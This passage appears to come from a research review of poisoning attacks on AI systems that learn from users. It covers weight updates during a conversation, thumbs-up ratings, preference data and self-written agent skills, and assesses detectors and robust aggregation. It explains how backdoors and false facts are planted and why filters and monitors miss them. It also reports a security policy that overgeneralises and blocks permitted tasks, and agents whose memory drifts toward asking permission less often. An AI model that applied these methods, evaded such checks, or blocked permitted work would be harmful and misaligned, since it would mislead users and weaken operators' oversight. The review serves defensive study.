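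This suggests that an attacker has to choose between teaching the adapter something useful and hiding from a content filter. But stealthy attacks can still succeed as ordinary jailbreaks. Without any weight updates, the two methods got a harmful answer on the first attempt 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the method and model.

The evidence for this trade-off is limited. These conversations had only four updates each, compared with 11 in the main experiment, and their designers had not intended them to change weights. Feng and colleagues also cite He and colleagues, who found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples can substantially weaken a model's safety if the examples are chosen for their similarity to harmful ones. It is unclear whether an attacker could do the same through a chat window.

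### If adapters were shared or merged

The damage in these experiments was narrow. With no conversation history, Qwen3 8B with an adapter from one attack gave harmful answers to 2.1% of the requests from the other 99 attacks, compared with 1% for the original model. The damage also ended with the session, so it affected no other user.

This protection depends on the service keeping each user's adapter separate, which is difficult when it processes many users' requests together. Services can normally do this because all users share the same weights. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) warn in *RW-TTT* that combining requests carelessly when weights are changing can corrupt a user's state. Their system records who owns each set of changes and which version is current. It served eight conversations about nine times as fast as handling them one at a time, so operators have a strong reason to combine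 requests despite this risk.

An operator might also share adapters between users on purpose, because a single conversation contains little to learn from. If everyone used one adapter and a stranger sent the attacker's final request immediately after the attack, the chance of a harmful answer would be about 8% instead of 1%, based on the figures for Qwen3 8B. Other people's messages might then gradually remove the effect, but Feng and colleagues did not test how quickly. Few honest users would send that request, so they would be at greater risk from an attack aimed at an ordinary question, which the experiments did not cover.

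If an operator merged the weight changes from 1,000 conversations by averaging them, the change from a single hostile conversation would shrink to a thousandth of its original size. If an attacker ran 100 of those conversations with the same aim, their combined effect would be about a tenth of the original size of one attack's change. If the operator added the changes instead, each attack would keep its full size.

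*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how hostile participants affect a model when each participant trains a separate adapter and a server averages the adapters. With 20% of participants hostile, Llama 3.1 8B's safety score fell from 76 to 21 out of 100. This attack was stronger than sending chat messages, because the hostile participants trained on harmful answers as well as questions. The result still shows that averaging gives little protection once attackers control a fifth of the contributions.

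Engram, a startup that launched in June with $98 million in funding (Quartz, 2026), trains a model to compress what it has studied into a compact memory. VCAOnline quotes the company as saying that the model can reuse this memory on every query. The memory is built from documents instead of chat messages, but a poisoned document could affect everyone who relies on the memory.

### Screening messages or watching the weights

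Feng and colleagues tested two safeguards, one that reads the messages and one that measures what the updates do to the model.

For the first, they used Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, to check each message in isolation, and ended the conversation as soon as it labelled one "unsafe". It caught all 100 attacks before the final request, on average at message 6.6.

They did not measure how often this classifier would interrupt ordinary conversations, but *PGuard* (2026), which presents a rival filter, gives some indication. It reports that the same version of Qwen3Guard flagged 13% of the real user messages in WildChat and 0.4% of the simple instructions in the Alpaca dataset. If each message had an independent 13% chance of being flagged, 78% of conversations would be interrupted within 11 messages. At 0.4%, about 5% would be.

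The higher estimate is probably much too high for the setup that Feng and colleagues used, because *PGuard* also counted messages that the classifier labelled "controversial", while Feng and colleagues stopped only at "unsafe". Some WildChat messages may also be unsafe, and flagged messages probably cluster in the same conversations. Even so, the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the filter is practical until someone measures its false alarms under the same rule.

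A service could reduce the harm from false alarms by continuing the conversation but not training on flagged messages. An honest user would then lose only an update. But the unflagged messages would still change the adapter, and Feng and colleagues did not test how much of the attack's effect would remain.

The other safeguard was a detector that Antonelli and colleagues had designed. The operator keeps a private list of 100 harmful requests, each with the beginning of a compliant answer, and measures how well the model predicts those answers before and after training. If $D$ is the drop in perplexity (a measure of how surprising the model finds a text) for each answer, the detector's score is

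$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } D}{\text{standard deviation of } D}.$$

A high score means harmful answers have become more predictable across the list. In the original tests, where attackers supplied harmful examples directly, the detector caught every attack with a false alarm rate of at most 2%. Antonelli and colleagues expected that attackers who knew about the detector could probably evade it.

In Feng and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 8B, the detector flagged none of the 100 attack conversations, including the 73 that succeeded, even though the attackers did not try to evade it. A new threshold, chosen using half of the conversations, flagged none of the attacks in the other half. Checking after every update instead of once at the end was no better, because at the original threshold it flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of 400 ordinary conversations from WildChat.

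The detector is designed to detect a broad change, but each attack mainly affected one request. Suppose an attack makes one of the 100 answers more predictable and leaves the others unchanged. The score is then 0.1 regardless of the size of that change, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. To pass this model's threshold of 0.77, at least 38 of the 100 answers would have to become more predictable by the same amount. The attackers' requests came from the same public collection as the detector's list, so even having the attacked request on the list was not enough to detect the attack.

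Monitoring the weights can detect attacks that change them in a more recognisable way. Tao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on adapter changes from known honest and hostile participants, then used it to reduce the influence of suspicious ones. With 30% of participants hostile, their best version raised the safety score from 15 to 77, about the same as with no attack. However, the hostile participants had trained on large amounts of harmful material, and eleven short messages about one request may not leave such a clear pattern.

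## False facts and insecure code taught through thumbs-up ratings

Ratings usually train a shared model, as they did with GPT-4o. An attacker who poisons them can therefore reach every user, whereas an adapter that belongs to one conversation can harm only the person in it. But the attacker can use ratings only to approve or disapprove of what the model wrote.

### From a rating to a change in the weights

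Preference tuning makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) does this with single ratings. For an answer with a rating $f$ of 1 (thumbs up) or −1 (thumbs down), the loss is

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,(r - z_0)\big), \qquad r = \log\frac{P_{\text{now}}}{P_{\text{before}}}.$$

$P_{\text{before}}$ is the probability the model gave to the answer before training, $P_{\text{now}}$ is the probability it gives now, and $z_0$ measures how far its answers to the same prompt have drifted overall. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from where it started.

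Before training, $r$ and $z_0$ are both zero, so every rating has a loss of 0.5. Suppose training raises an answer's probability from 10% to 40%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, and ignoring $z_0$, the loss becomes 0.47 if the user liked the answer and 0.53 if they disliked it. Training lowers the total loss, so it makes liked answers more probable.

Other methods learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to widen the gap in $r$ between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

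### When the attacker writes or labels the data

Early attacks on preference tuning assumed more access than a user has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest annotator, someone the developer relies on to compare answers. The annotator writes harmful requests ending in a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful of two answers as better.

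With 212 poisoned comparisons, 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Putting the backdoor into the chat model required poisoning about 5% of the data, or about 2,100 comparisons. The annotator doesn't control the later stage of training, when the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Fewer poisoned comparisons were enough if training lasted longer or the attacker targeted only one harmful topic.

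*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who writes whole comparisons, including the answers, to make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, without a trigger. When 1% to 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, in 80% to 95% of cases the reward model scored the attacker's kind of answer above the one people had preferred. In most experiments, a single round of training on the highest-scoring answers doubled how often the language model wrote what the attacker wanted. The poisoned answers looked too much like ordinary ones for a filter to find them, but training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened the attack.

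DPO can be easier to poison if the attacker chooses the comparisons well. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that reverses the labels on the comparisons that influence training most. On Llama 2 7B, reversing 0.5% of the labels this way made triggered answers about as harmful as reversing 4% at random. The attacker needs a copy of the model trained on the clean data to find those comparisons, and the best ones for Llama were almost entirely different from the best ones for two other models. Attacks without a trigger needed far more poison. Even with careful selection, it took 25% of the data to match the effect of 50% chosen at random.

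### Prompts without ratings

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who has no control over labels. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends prompts, and a reward model that the attacker cannot tamper with scores the answers. The attack relies on the reward model's mistakes: the attacker looks for prompts that contain a particular politician's name and draw toxic answers that a reward model still scores highly. If the developer trains on these prompts, the model learns to be toxic when the name appears.

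With 1% of the prompts poisoned, the strongest version of the attack made Llama 2 7B's answers 227% more toxic when the prompt contained the name than when it did not. A classifier's average toxicity score rose from 0.078 to 0.254, so most answers were probably still mild. A simpler version, which selected existing prompts instead of optimising new ones, raised toxicity by 26.5%. The reward models in these experiments were small classifiers of toxicity or sentiment, which may be easier to fool than a commercial reward model.

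Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten users could supply 1% of the prompts, based on training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 and an average of about 38 prompts per user. Larger training sets would require proportionally more users.

### Combining prompts with ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (posted online in July 2025 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) considers an attacker who can only write prompts and rate responses, like any user of a chat service. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when it picks the false one. In one experiment, the false statement described an invented African animal called a "wag", and the true one was that no such species exists. In a stronger version of the attack, the prompt also includes a question other people might ask, such as what a wag is, so that the model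 associates the false answer with that question.

The model has to be undecided for this to work. Suppose it makes the false statement with probability $p$. The attacker can approve of the statement only when it appears, which is a fraction $p$ of the time. When it does appear, the thumbs up pushes the model towards it by an amount proportional to $1-p$, because an answer that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely. The average effect of each attempt is therefore proportional to

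$$p(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. If the attacker simply asks what a wag is, the model will rarely give the false answer. If the attacker orders the model to repeat the false statement, it will nearly always comply, and approving of its obedience teaches it almost nothing.

Asking for a random choice puts $p$ near 0.5. The false statement appeared in 43% of GPT-5's answers, 47% of those from the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 68% of those from Zephyr 7B. Even at 68%, each attempt has 87% of the maximum effect. The prompt therefore also works on GPT-5, a much stronger model, but the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the ratings.

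### What 200 ratings changed

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr 7B with KTO on 2,000 ratings. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, the public collection that Khattar and colleagues also used. For comparison, they also tested an attacker who could put questions and false answers directly into the training data. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

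| Attacker's aim | What the attacker controls | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | The training data itself | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal | Prompts and ratings | 51% | No effect |
| Invented animal | Prompts and ratings, with the question included | 65% | No effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 81% | No effect |
| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |

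Before the attack, the model chose the invented animal in 5% of the multiple-choice tests. The basic attack raised this to 51%, but each question had only two options, so guessing would score about 50%. The attack may have made the model unsure whether wags exist without persuading it that they do. The 65% result is better evidence that the model had come to favour the false statement.

The false news included a 9% fall in the S&P 500 and an emergency rise in interest rates. The unpoisoned model chose such claims 34% of the time, perhaps because it had no firm knowledge that contradicted them. A model trained on 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones chose them 73% of the time.

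In the coding test, the attacker wanted the model to write programs that fetch data from a website without checking the site's identity, which lets a third party intercept the data. Programmers sometimes write such code to get around an error, so the model had already picked up the habit, and the attack only had to make it more common. This may be why insecure code was the only one of the three aims to succeed in open-ended answers at this volume. But *LLM Hypnosis* doesn't report the unpoisoned model's rate, so it is unclear how much of the 60% the attack caused.

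The poisoned models scored about the same as before on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge. An operator who ran only that kind of test would not have noticed the attack.

### Where the attack failed

The model mostly didn't repeat the false facts when asked open questions, which are what people usually ask a chatbot. The researchers tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 ratings, with 10%, 30% and 40% of the ratings poisoned. In every case, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news, even with 2,000 poisoned ratings, ten times as many as in the main experiments.

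In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, 5,000 of them poisoned, 16% of open-ended answers contained the false claim. The researchers suggest that with enough poisoned ratings the attack would overcome the model's earlier knowledge. That is possible, but an attack that must poison half the training data to get this result is much less of a threat than the multiple-choice results imply.

An attacker who could write the training data got the false claim into 93% of open-ended answers with 200 examples, so the amount of poison is probably not the whole explanation. That attacker's examples contained the plain question and the false answer. The user's examples also contained an instruction to choose at random between two statements, and the model may have learned mainly how to respond to such a choice. A multiple-choice test also presents two statements, so it resembles the user's prompts more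 than an ordinary question does.

The training settings also differed. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used one-fifth of the learning rate (the size of each training step) and went through the data three times instead of once, to stop the model from collapsing. The multiple-choice and open-ended results therefore come from different trained models, and the multiple-choice training was more aggressive.

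The attack was also weak under DPO. With 200 poisoned pairs among 2,000, the model chose the false statement about 11% of the time in multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. The paper is unclear about whether 11% is the rate itself or the increase over the original model. The researchers call these effects comparable to those under KTO, which is hard to reconcile with the KTO figures of 51% and 65%. The results do show some effect under both methods.

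*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar weakness with a different attack, in which 10% of the DPO pairs were meant to teach the model to speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. One possible reason is that DPO rewards widening the gap between two answers, which training can do by making the rejected answer less likely without making the attacker's answer common. Pathmanathan and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat DPO as a defence, although their attacker could choose which labels to reverse and a chat user cannot.

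The models trained in *LLM Hypnosis* all had about 7 billion parameters, and the feedback logs were simulated. A program assembled the poisoned examples from prepared statements and assigned the ratings. A commercial service might filter the conversations, combine ratings with other signals, or limit how many ratings it accepts from one account. The experiments show that ratings can carry false information into a model's weights, but not that anyone could do this to a commercial chatbot.

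### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

The result with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 suggests that an attacker does not need to poison a large share of the data. In the main experiment, 200 poisoned ratings made up 10% of the data, and the model chose the false news 81% of the time. With half as many poisoned ratings, making up about 1% of the data, it still did so 73% of the time.

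Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the models write gibberish after a trigger. As is usual, larger models were trained on more text, with the largest getting over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

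The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example answers. When researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. A backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset.

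Other details of training mattered more than the amount of clean data. Cutting GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. On Llama, poisoned examples concentrated at the start of fine-tuning were mostly ineffective, because later clean examples removed the backdoor. A service that keeps training on new traffic might lose a backdoor in the same way, so an attacker may have to keep supplying poisoned examples.

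Two later studies support, with qualifications, the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden commands, and varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data over 161 training runs on Qwen3 4B. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it often did with 1,000 or more. The share of poisoned data had no consistent effect. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' hundredfold range. Clean data also helped the attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden. When there was at least as much clean data as poison, 31 of the 36 backdoored models issued hidden commands on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

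*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean data can strengthen an attack. The unwanted behaviour was answering someone called Michael in German. Gemma 3 4B did not learn it from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, however long it trained, but did learn it when the poisoned examples were mixed with clean ones.

Adding clean examples eventually weakened small attacks. With 500 poisoned examples and 128 examples in each update, the behaviour became less common once the dataset exceeded about 64,000 examples, when each update contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of the behaviour in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs may therefore be nearly constant over a wide range of dataset sizes, but not at every size, and it differs greatly between attacks.

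Theory gives some support to the opposite view. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of comparisons an attacker must add to a preference dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size. But the attacker in that proof wants the trained model to match a chosen target across all its behaviour. Souly and colleagues' attacker only wants one response to one trigger, and because the honest data never contains the trigger, nothing in it contradicts that response.

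### Why honest ratings may not cancel the poison

*LLM Hypnosis* proposes a similar explanation for its own results. The poisoned ratings all push the weights in the same direction, while honest ratings on other subjects push them in largely unrelated directions. The honest ratings therefore neither strengthen nor cancel the poison, however many there are.

Suppose each poisoned rating moves the weights one unit towards the false claim, and each honest rating on another subject moves them 0.05 units towards or away from it at random. The 200 poisoned ratings add up to 200 units. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so 1,800 honest ratings would typically add up to 0.05 × √1800, or about 2 units, and 10,000 would add up to about 5. These numbers are invented, and the researchers did not measure which way their ratings pushed the weights, but the hypothesis fits the small effect of dilution.

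If honest users asked about the same subject as the attacker, their ratings would push directly against the false news. Few people ask what a wag is, but many ask about interest rates. Their ratings might still have less effect than the attacker's. If the model gives the false answer to a plain question 5% of the time, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475, about a fifth of its value for an attacker who has made the model undecided. Honest ratings would have more effect as the false answer became more common. *LLM Hypnosis* did not test this, since its ordinary ratings were not about the attacker's subjects.

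A result from Yang and colleagues shows how both views of dilution can be right. They study attackers who reverse labels, in a simplified model trained with DPO. To move the model to particular target weights, the attacker must reverse at least

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

labels, where $g$ is the combined pull of the honest data, and of a penalty for moving, away from the target. An added comparison cannot push harder than a reversed one, so the same minimum applies to an attacker who adds data. If the honest comparisons contradict the target, each new one increases $g$, and the attacker needs more poison as the dataset grows. If they concern unrelated features, $g$ stays about the same size, and so does the minimum.

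*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) assumes that each training example concerns one of many separate items and that the poison is scattered among them at random. When there are few examples per item, most items receive no poison and a few receive a single poisoned example. When there are many, each item receives clean and poisoned examples in roughly the overall proportions, so the poison share starts to matter. An attacker would instead concentrate the poison on one item, preferably one that honest users rarely mention.

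The attack's success depends on how many poisoned examples the operator trains on. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, adding clean data lengthened training and removed none of the poisoned examples. An operator with a million ratings might instead train on a random sample of 20,000. If 200 of the million were poisoned, the sample would contain only about four of them. With a fixed sample size, the number of poisoned examples used in training would depend on the attacker's share of the full log.

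## Agents that write their own skills from past tasks

A deployed agent can also learn from its users without changing its weights. After some tasks, it writes notes on what worked and what went wrong, and it loads them as instructions when a similar task comes up. A note may be a one-line lesson or a "skill", a document that explains how to do a certain kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached.

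Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, divide such an agent into a solver and an evolver, both language models. The solver carries out the tasks. The evolver reads the records of a batch of tasks, including whether each one succeeded, and adds or rewrites skills for the solver to use next.

The method can bring large gains. Letta's *Skill Learning*, the company's account of its own agent program, reports that learned skills raised the agent's score on Terminal Bench 2.0 by 15.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 36.8%, which implies a rise from about 43% to 58%. In *Teaching Agents to Teach Themselves*, a student project with Microsoft, Kang and Mikolajczyk (2026) turned an agent's earlier attempts at support tickets into skills and nearly doubled its success on the hardest tickets.

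This is still training on deployment traffic, because users' tasks shape the skills the evolver writes, and those skills change how the agent handles later tasks. Some systems pool everyone's records, so one user's tasks can affect other users. Other systems keep separate skills for each user, so an attacker has to get into the victim's account or plant text that the victim's agent will read.

An operator can read, correct or delete a skill, which is the main difference from weight updates made during a conversation. A bad lesson can also take effect faster, since one update can add a complete rule.

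All the experiments described here used benchmarks, simulated workplaces or the researchers' own copies of agent programs, rather than live commercial services.

### What reading and deleting can miss

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection readable text gives. The researchers wrote 65 records of harmful actions disguised as routine work, such as sending data to an outsider as a "backup", and added them directly to the material that two skill-writing systems learn from. On one system, a language model judge flagged 98.5% of the records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the 264 skills made from them. On the other, it flagged 100% of the records and 44% of the skills.

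Part of this drop may be justified, since the first system made about four skills from each record and some of them may contain only harmless steps. But names and descriptions also made the judge too lenient. In a sample of 30 skills, it flagged 37% when given only their contents and 10% when also given their names and descriptions.

Deleting the original records left the skills in place. Before the researchers deleted the records, the system selected a policy-violating skill ten times across 25 test tasks. Afterwards, it did so eight times. These figures count selections of a bad skill, not any harm the agent then did. An operator therefore needs to know which skills came from which records.

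### A backdoor taught through ordinary access

In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026), the attacker has less access and can only send tasks and read the replies. The planted tasks lead the agent to take an extra action whenever a trigger is present, and to state the rule it is following. Because the same pattern appears in many records, the evolver may save it as a useful procedure. In the paper's illustration, an agent that edits invoices learns to change the payment account when a certain phrase appears. The experiments used harmless extra actions, such as adding a code to an answer.

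Each experiment used one batch of 40 records, 20 of them from planted tasks. The researchers then tested the agent on new tasks involving search results, office documents and spreadsheets. With the open model Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate was 46% on one skill-writing system and 51% on another, compared with zero when the agent had learned from clean tasks. Accuracy on tasks without the trigger fell by three and five percentage points on the two systems, which could be due to chance in a test of this size.

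These success rates understate how well the agent learned the backdoor, because an attack counted only if the agent also completed the task correctly. The Qwen model completed about half of the triggered tasks, and it took the extra action in more than 90% of those. With GPT-5.5, which completed more tasks, the attack success rate rose to about 70%.

Five planted tasks out of 40 were enough for a 39% success rate. Planting all 40 did not raise the rate, probably because the evolver then saw no ordinary tasks showing when the rule should not apply. The backdoor also survived five further updates on clean tasks, with success rates between 42% and 47%. By contrast, in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, later clean examples removed backdoors from the weights. Clean tasks never trigger the evolver's rule, so they give it no particular reason to delete the rule.

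The attack is less reliable on other systems. When Lin and colleagues repeated it on four skill-writing systems, using Kimi K2.5, its success rate averaged 37.6% and ranged from zero to 97%. They then used their own copy of the agent to see where each attempt failed and revise the planted tasks. With 20 planted tasks added to 40 or 50 ordinary ones, the revised attack averaged 79.6% and lowered accuracy on ordinary work by about one point. Their attacker also knew the ordinary tasks and set the official answers to the planted ones, which few users could do.

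### Sound lessons applied too widely

A planted lesson can do harm without a trigger or an openly bad instruction. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten conversations about unusual cases, with warnings that choosing the wrong method would be disastrous. The agents turned these cases into general rules. After reading about trips ruined by extreme weather, one agent decided to check the forecast before every booking, even for an indoor business meeting. Another learned to favour the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences, so it chose dengue fever for a patient who had chikungunya.

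The table gives results for GPT-4o in an agent with a memory built on LangChain, a software toolkit.

| Test | Accuracy after clean learning | Accuracy after the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 93% | 39% | 59% |
| Medical exam questions | 86% | 45% | 52% |
| Tool use | 99% | 88% | 72% |

For tool use, success meant making the agent take unnecessary steps, and the average number of steps rose from 1.2 to 2.8. Without the warnings, the same cases and solutions succeeded only 10% to 18% of the time.

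Unlike the backdoor, this attack damages ordinary work, so an operator who tests the agent after each update should notice it. The attack was strongest when every case in the batch was planted, and weak when the agent reviewed the planted cases alongside many normal ones. The backdoor may have needed a smaller share of planted cases because normal mathematics problems contradict a bad rule about mathematics but not a backdoor.

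Security software can overgeneralise in the same way. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studied SED, a defence that watches an agent, identifies harmful actions and writes rules to prevent them. In a simulated Slack workspace, the attacker hid an instruction in material the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged this harmful. But the rule SED wrote could treat any membership change as dangerous, including changes the user had asked for.

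One planted episode was enough to make the agent fail at legitimate tasks, and planting more made no difference. Over ten runs, its success on legitimate membership and invitation tasks fell from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52% of them. The agent still completed every unrelated task, and SED blocked all 60 repeats of the original attack, so a test of security alone would not have detected the problem.

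The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. Nemotron, the model in the main experiment, usually did, and so did gpt-oss-120b. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never did, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Five more direct attacks on SED also failed, including one that planted false reports of successful harm in the agent's tools.

### Damage without an attacker

Some of this damage can happen without an attacker. Noor and Jiang found that SED sometimes judged legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, to be harmful and could then write a restrictive rule. They did not measure how often this happened.

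Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, measured a similar effect in OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps notes about its user and its own working habits. They ran 70 routine conversations of 24 turns each, plus four versions of each with one hidden malicious instruction added. They then scored the changes to the agent's stored files.

The score covers three kinds of change: asking permission less often, using tools more freely and acting with fewer checks. A set of rules rates each kind from 0 to 3 for every changed file. A file's score is the average of its three ratings times a weight of 1 to 3 for the file's importance, and the total is the sum of the file scores. A change to the main memory file, which has a weight of 3, would score 5 if its ratings were 2, 2 and 1.

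| Model | Routine conversations | Average of the four attacked versions | Most harmful attacked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

On average, the hidden instruction made a noticeable difference only on Grok. Comparing a poisoned agent with a brand-new one could therefore overstate the attack's effect by including changes that ordinary use would have caused. The right comparison is with an agent that has learned from a similar amount of honest traffic. This matters most for gradual changes in caution, and less for a backdoor like Luo and colleagues', since an agent is very unlikely to learn that particular action by accident.

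The routine conversations may exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.4 wrote them around seven patterns of interaction, including the gradual erosion of confirmation. Conversations based on 50 real chats produced lower scores, but the scores were still above zero for every model. The score also measures what the agent stored, not whether it later did anything harmful. Scoring often rated changes as more serious than human reviewers did.

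### How the defences performed

Defences that looked for malicious text did poorly, while those that tested a lesson against other cases did better. The table covers the defences for which the papers give comparable results with and without protection.

| Defence | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained version of gpt-oss-20b (Luo and colleagues) | Backdoor success | 54% | 43% |
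| Safety-trained version of gpt-oss-120b (Luo and colleagues) | Backdoor success | 48% | 52% |
| Filter for malicious prompts (Wang and colleagues) | Attack success, mathematics | 59% | 59% |
| Model that audits prompts and memories (Wang and colleagues) | Attack success, mathematics | 59% | 40% |
| Search for other cases before writing a rule (Wang and colleagues) | Attack success, mathematics | 59% | 37% |
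| Debate between several agents (Wang and colleagues) | Attack success, mathematics | 59% | 29% |
| Matching legitimate example (Noor and Jiang) | Legitimate tasks completed | 52% | 82% |
| Test for overly broad rules (Noor and Jiang) | Legitimate tasks completed | 52% | 88% |
| StateGuard (Xu and colleagues) | Harm score, GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 0.05 |

Noor and Jiang's two fixes both use legitimate examples to keep SED's rules from blocking too much. The first shows SED a legitimate action similar to the attack while it writes the rule. The second generates eight legitimate requests, checks whether the new rule would block them, and has SED narrow the rule if necessary. Neither fix weakened protection against the original attack. It is unclear which is better, because their order reversed on gpt-oss-120b, where the similar action raised completion from 44% to 72% and the eight-request check raised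 it to 60%. The agent still refused some requests when the rule was correct, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

StateGuard reviews each change to the agent's files after a conversation and reverses those that look risky. In its strongest form, it missed 4% to 5% of the risky changes but also reversed 49% to 61% of the harmless ones. Xu and colleagues call this acceptable for a defence that puts safety first, but reversing about half of the harmless changes removes much of the benefit of giving the agent a memory. They suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead.

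Monitoring an agent's actions can catch a harmful skill whose text looked harmless. In Ying and colleagues' small trial, a monitor with a fixed list of risky actions prevented every violation across 15 test tasks on one system. On the other system, violations occurred in 85% of tasks because the skills described the same actions in different words. This fell to 20% after the researchers extended the list to cover the failures they had seen, so a new attack might succeed more often.

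Even a perfect check of each lesson would miss harm that comes from a combination of lessons. In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lessons that seemed harmless separately led agents to comply with 86% of harmful requests on average, but the rate was much lower when only a few of the lessons were present. An operator would have to test the agent with all its stored lessons available, and test it again whenever a new one is added.

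## Limiting how far any contributor can move the model

An operator who cannot tell which contributions are malicious can still limit how far each one moves the model. Robust aggregation combines contributions so that a minority of bad ones cannot move the result far. Before that step, a contribution cap can limit how much training data one account or source supplies. Neither requires anyone to read the data, but both work best when most contributors are honest and each account belongs to a different person.

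### Combining seven numbers, two of them malicious

Most training methods average the changes that different examples would make to the weights. Suppose five honest users' data would raise one weight by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 units, an average of 4, and two attackers each push for 100. The average of all seven is 31.4. If the attackers push for 1,000 instead, it is 289. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious entry can set any weighted average to whatever value the attacker likes. ("Byzantine" is an engineering term for a component that may behave in any way at all.)

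Several rules prevent this. The median, which MedBN uses to protect image classifiers, is the middle value, here 6. The trimmed mean drops a few values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping two at each end leaves 4, 6 and 7, which average 5.7. Clipping lowers any value above a limit to that limit before averaging. With a limit of 10, the average is also 5.7.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks the entry closest to its neighbours and discards the others. If there are $n$ entries and the operator expects at most $f$ malicious ones, entry $v_i$ gets the score

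$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N(i)$ contains its $n-f-2$ nearest entries, which is three here. The 4 has the lowest score, 2² + 2² + 3² = 17, so Krum picks it. Each 100 scores 17,485.

Krum ignores distant entries because attackers could otherwise cooperate. If one attacker sent 1,000 and the other sent 170, the average of all seven entries would be 170. A rule that picked the entry with the smallest total squared distance to the others would then choose the second attacker's, because it is the closest to the average.

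The table compares the rules on this attack and on a quieter one, in which both attackers send 7.

| Rule | Both attackers send 100 | Both attackers send 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 31.4 | 4.9 |
| Median | 6 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Clipping at 10 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Krum | 4 | 7 |

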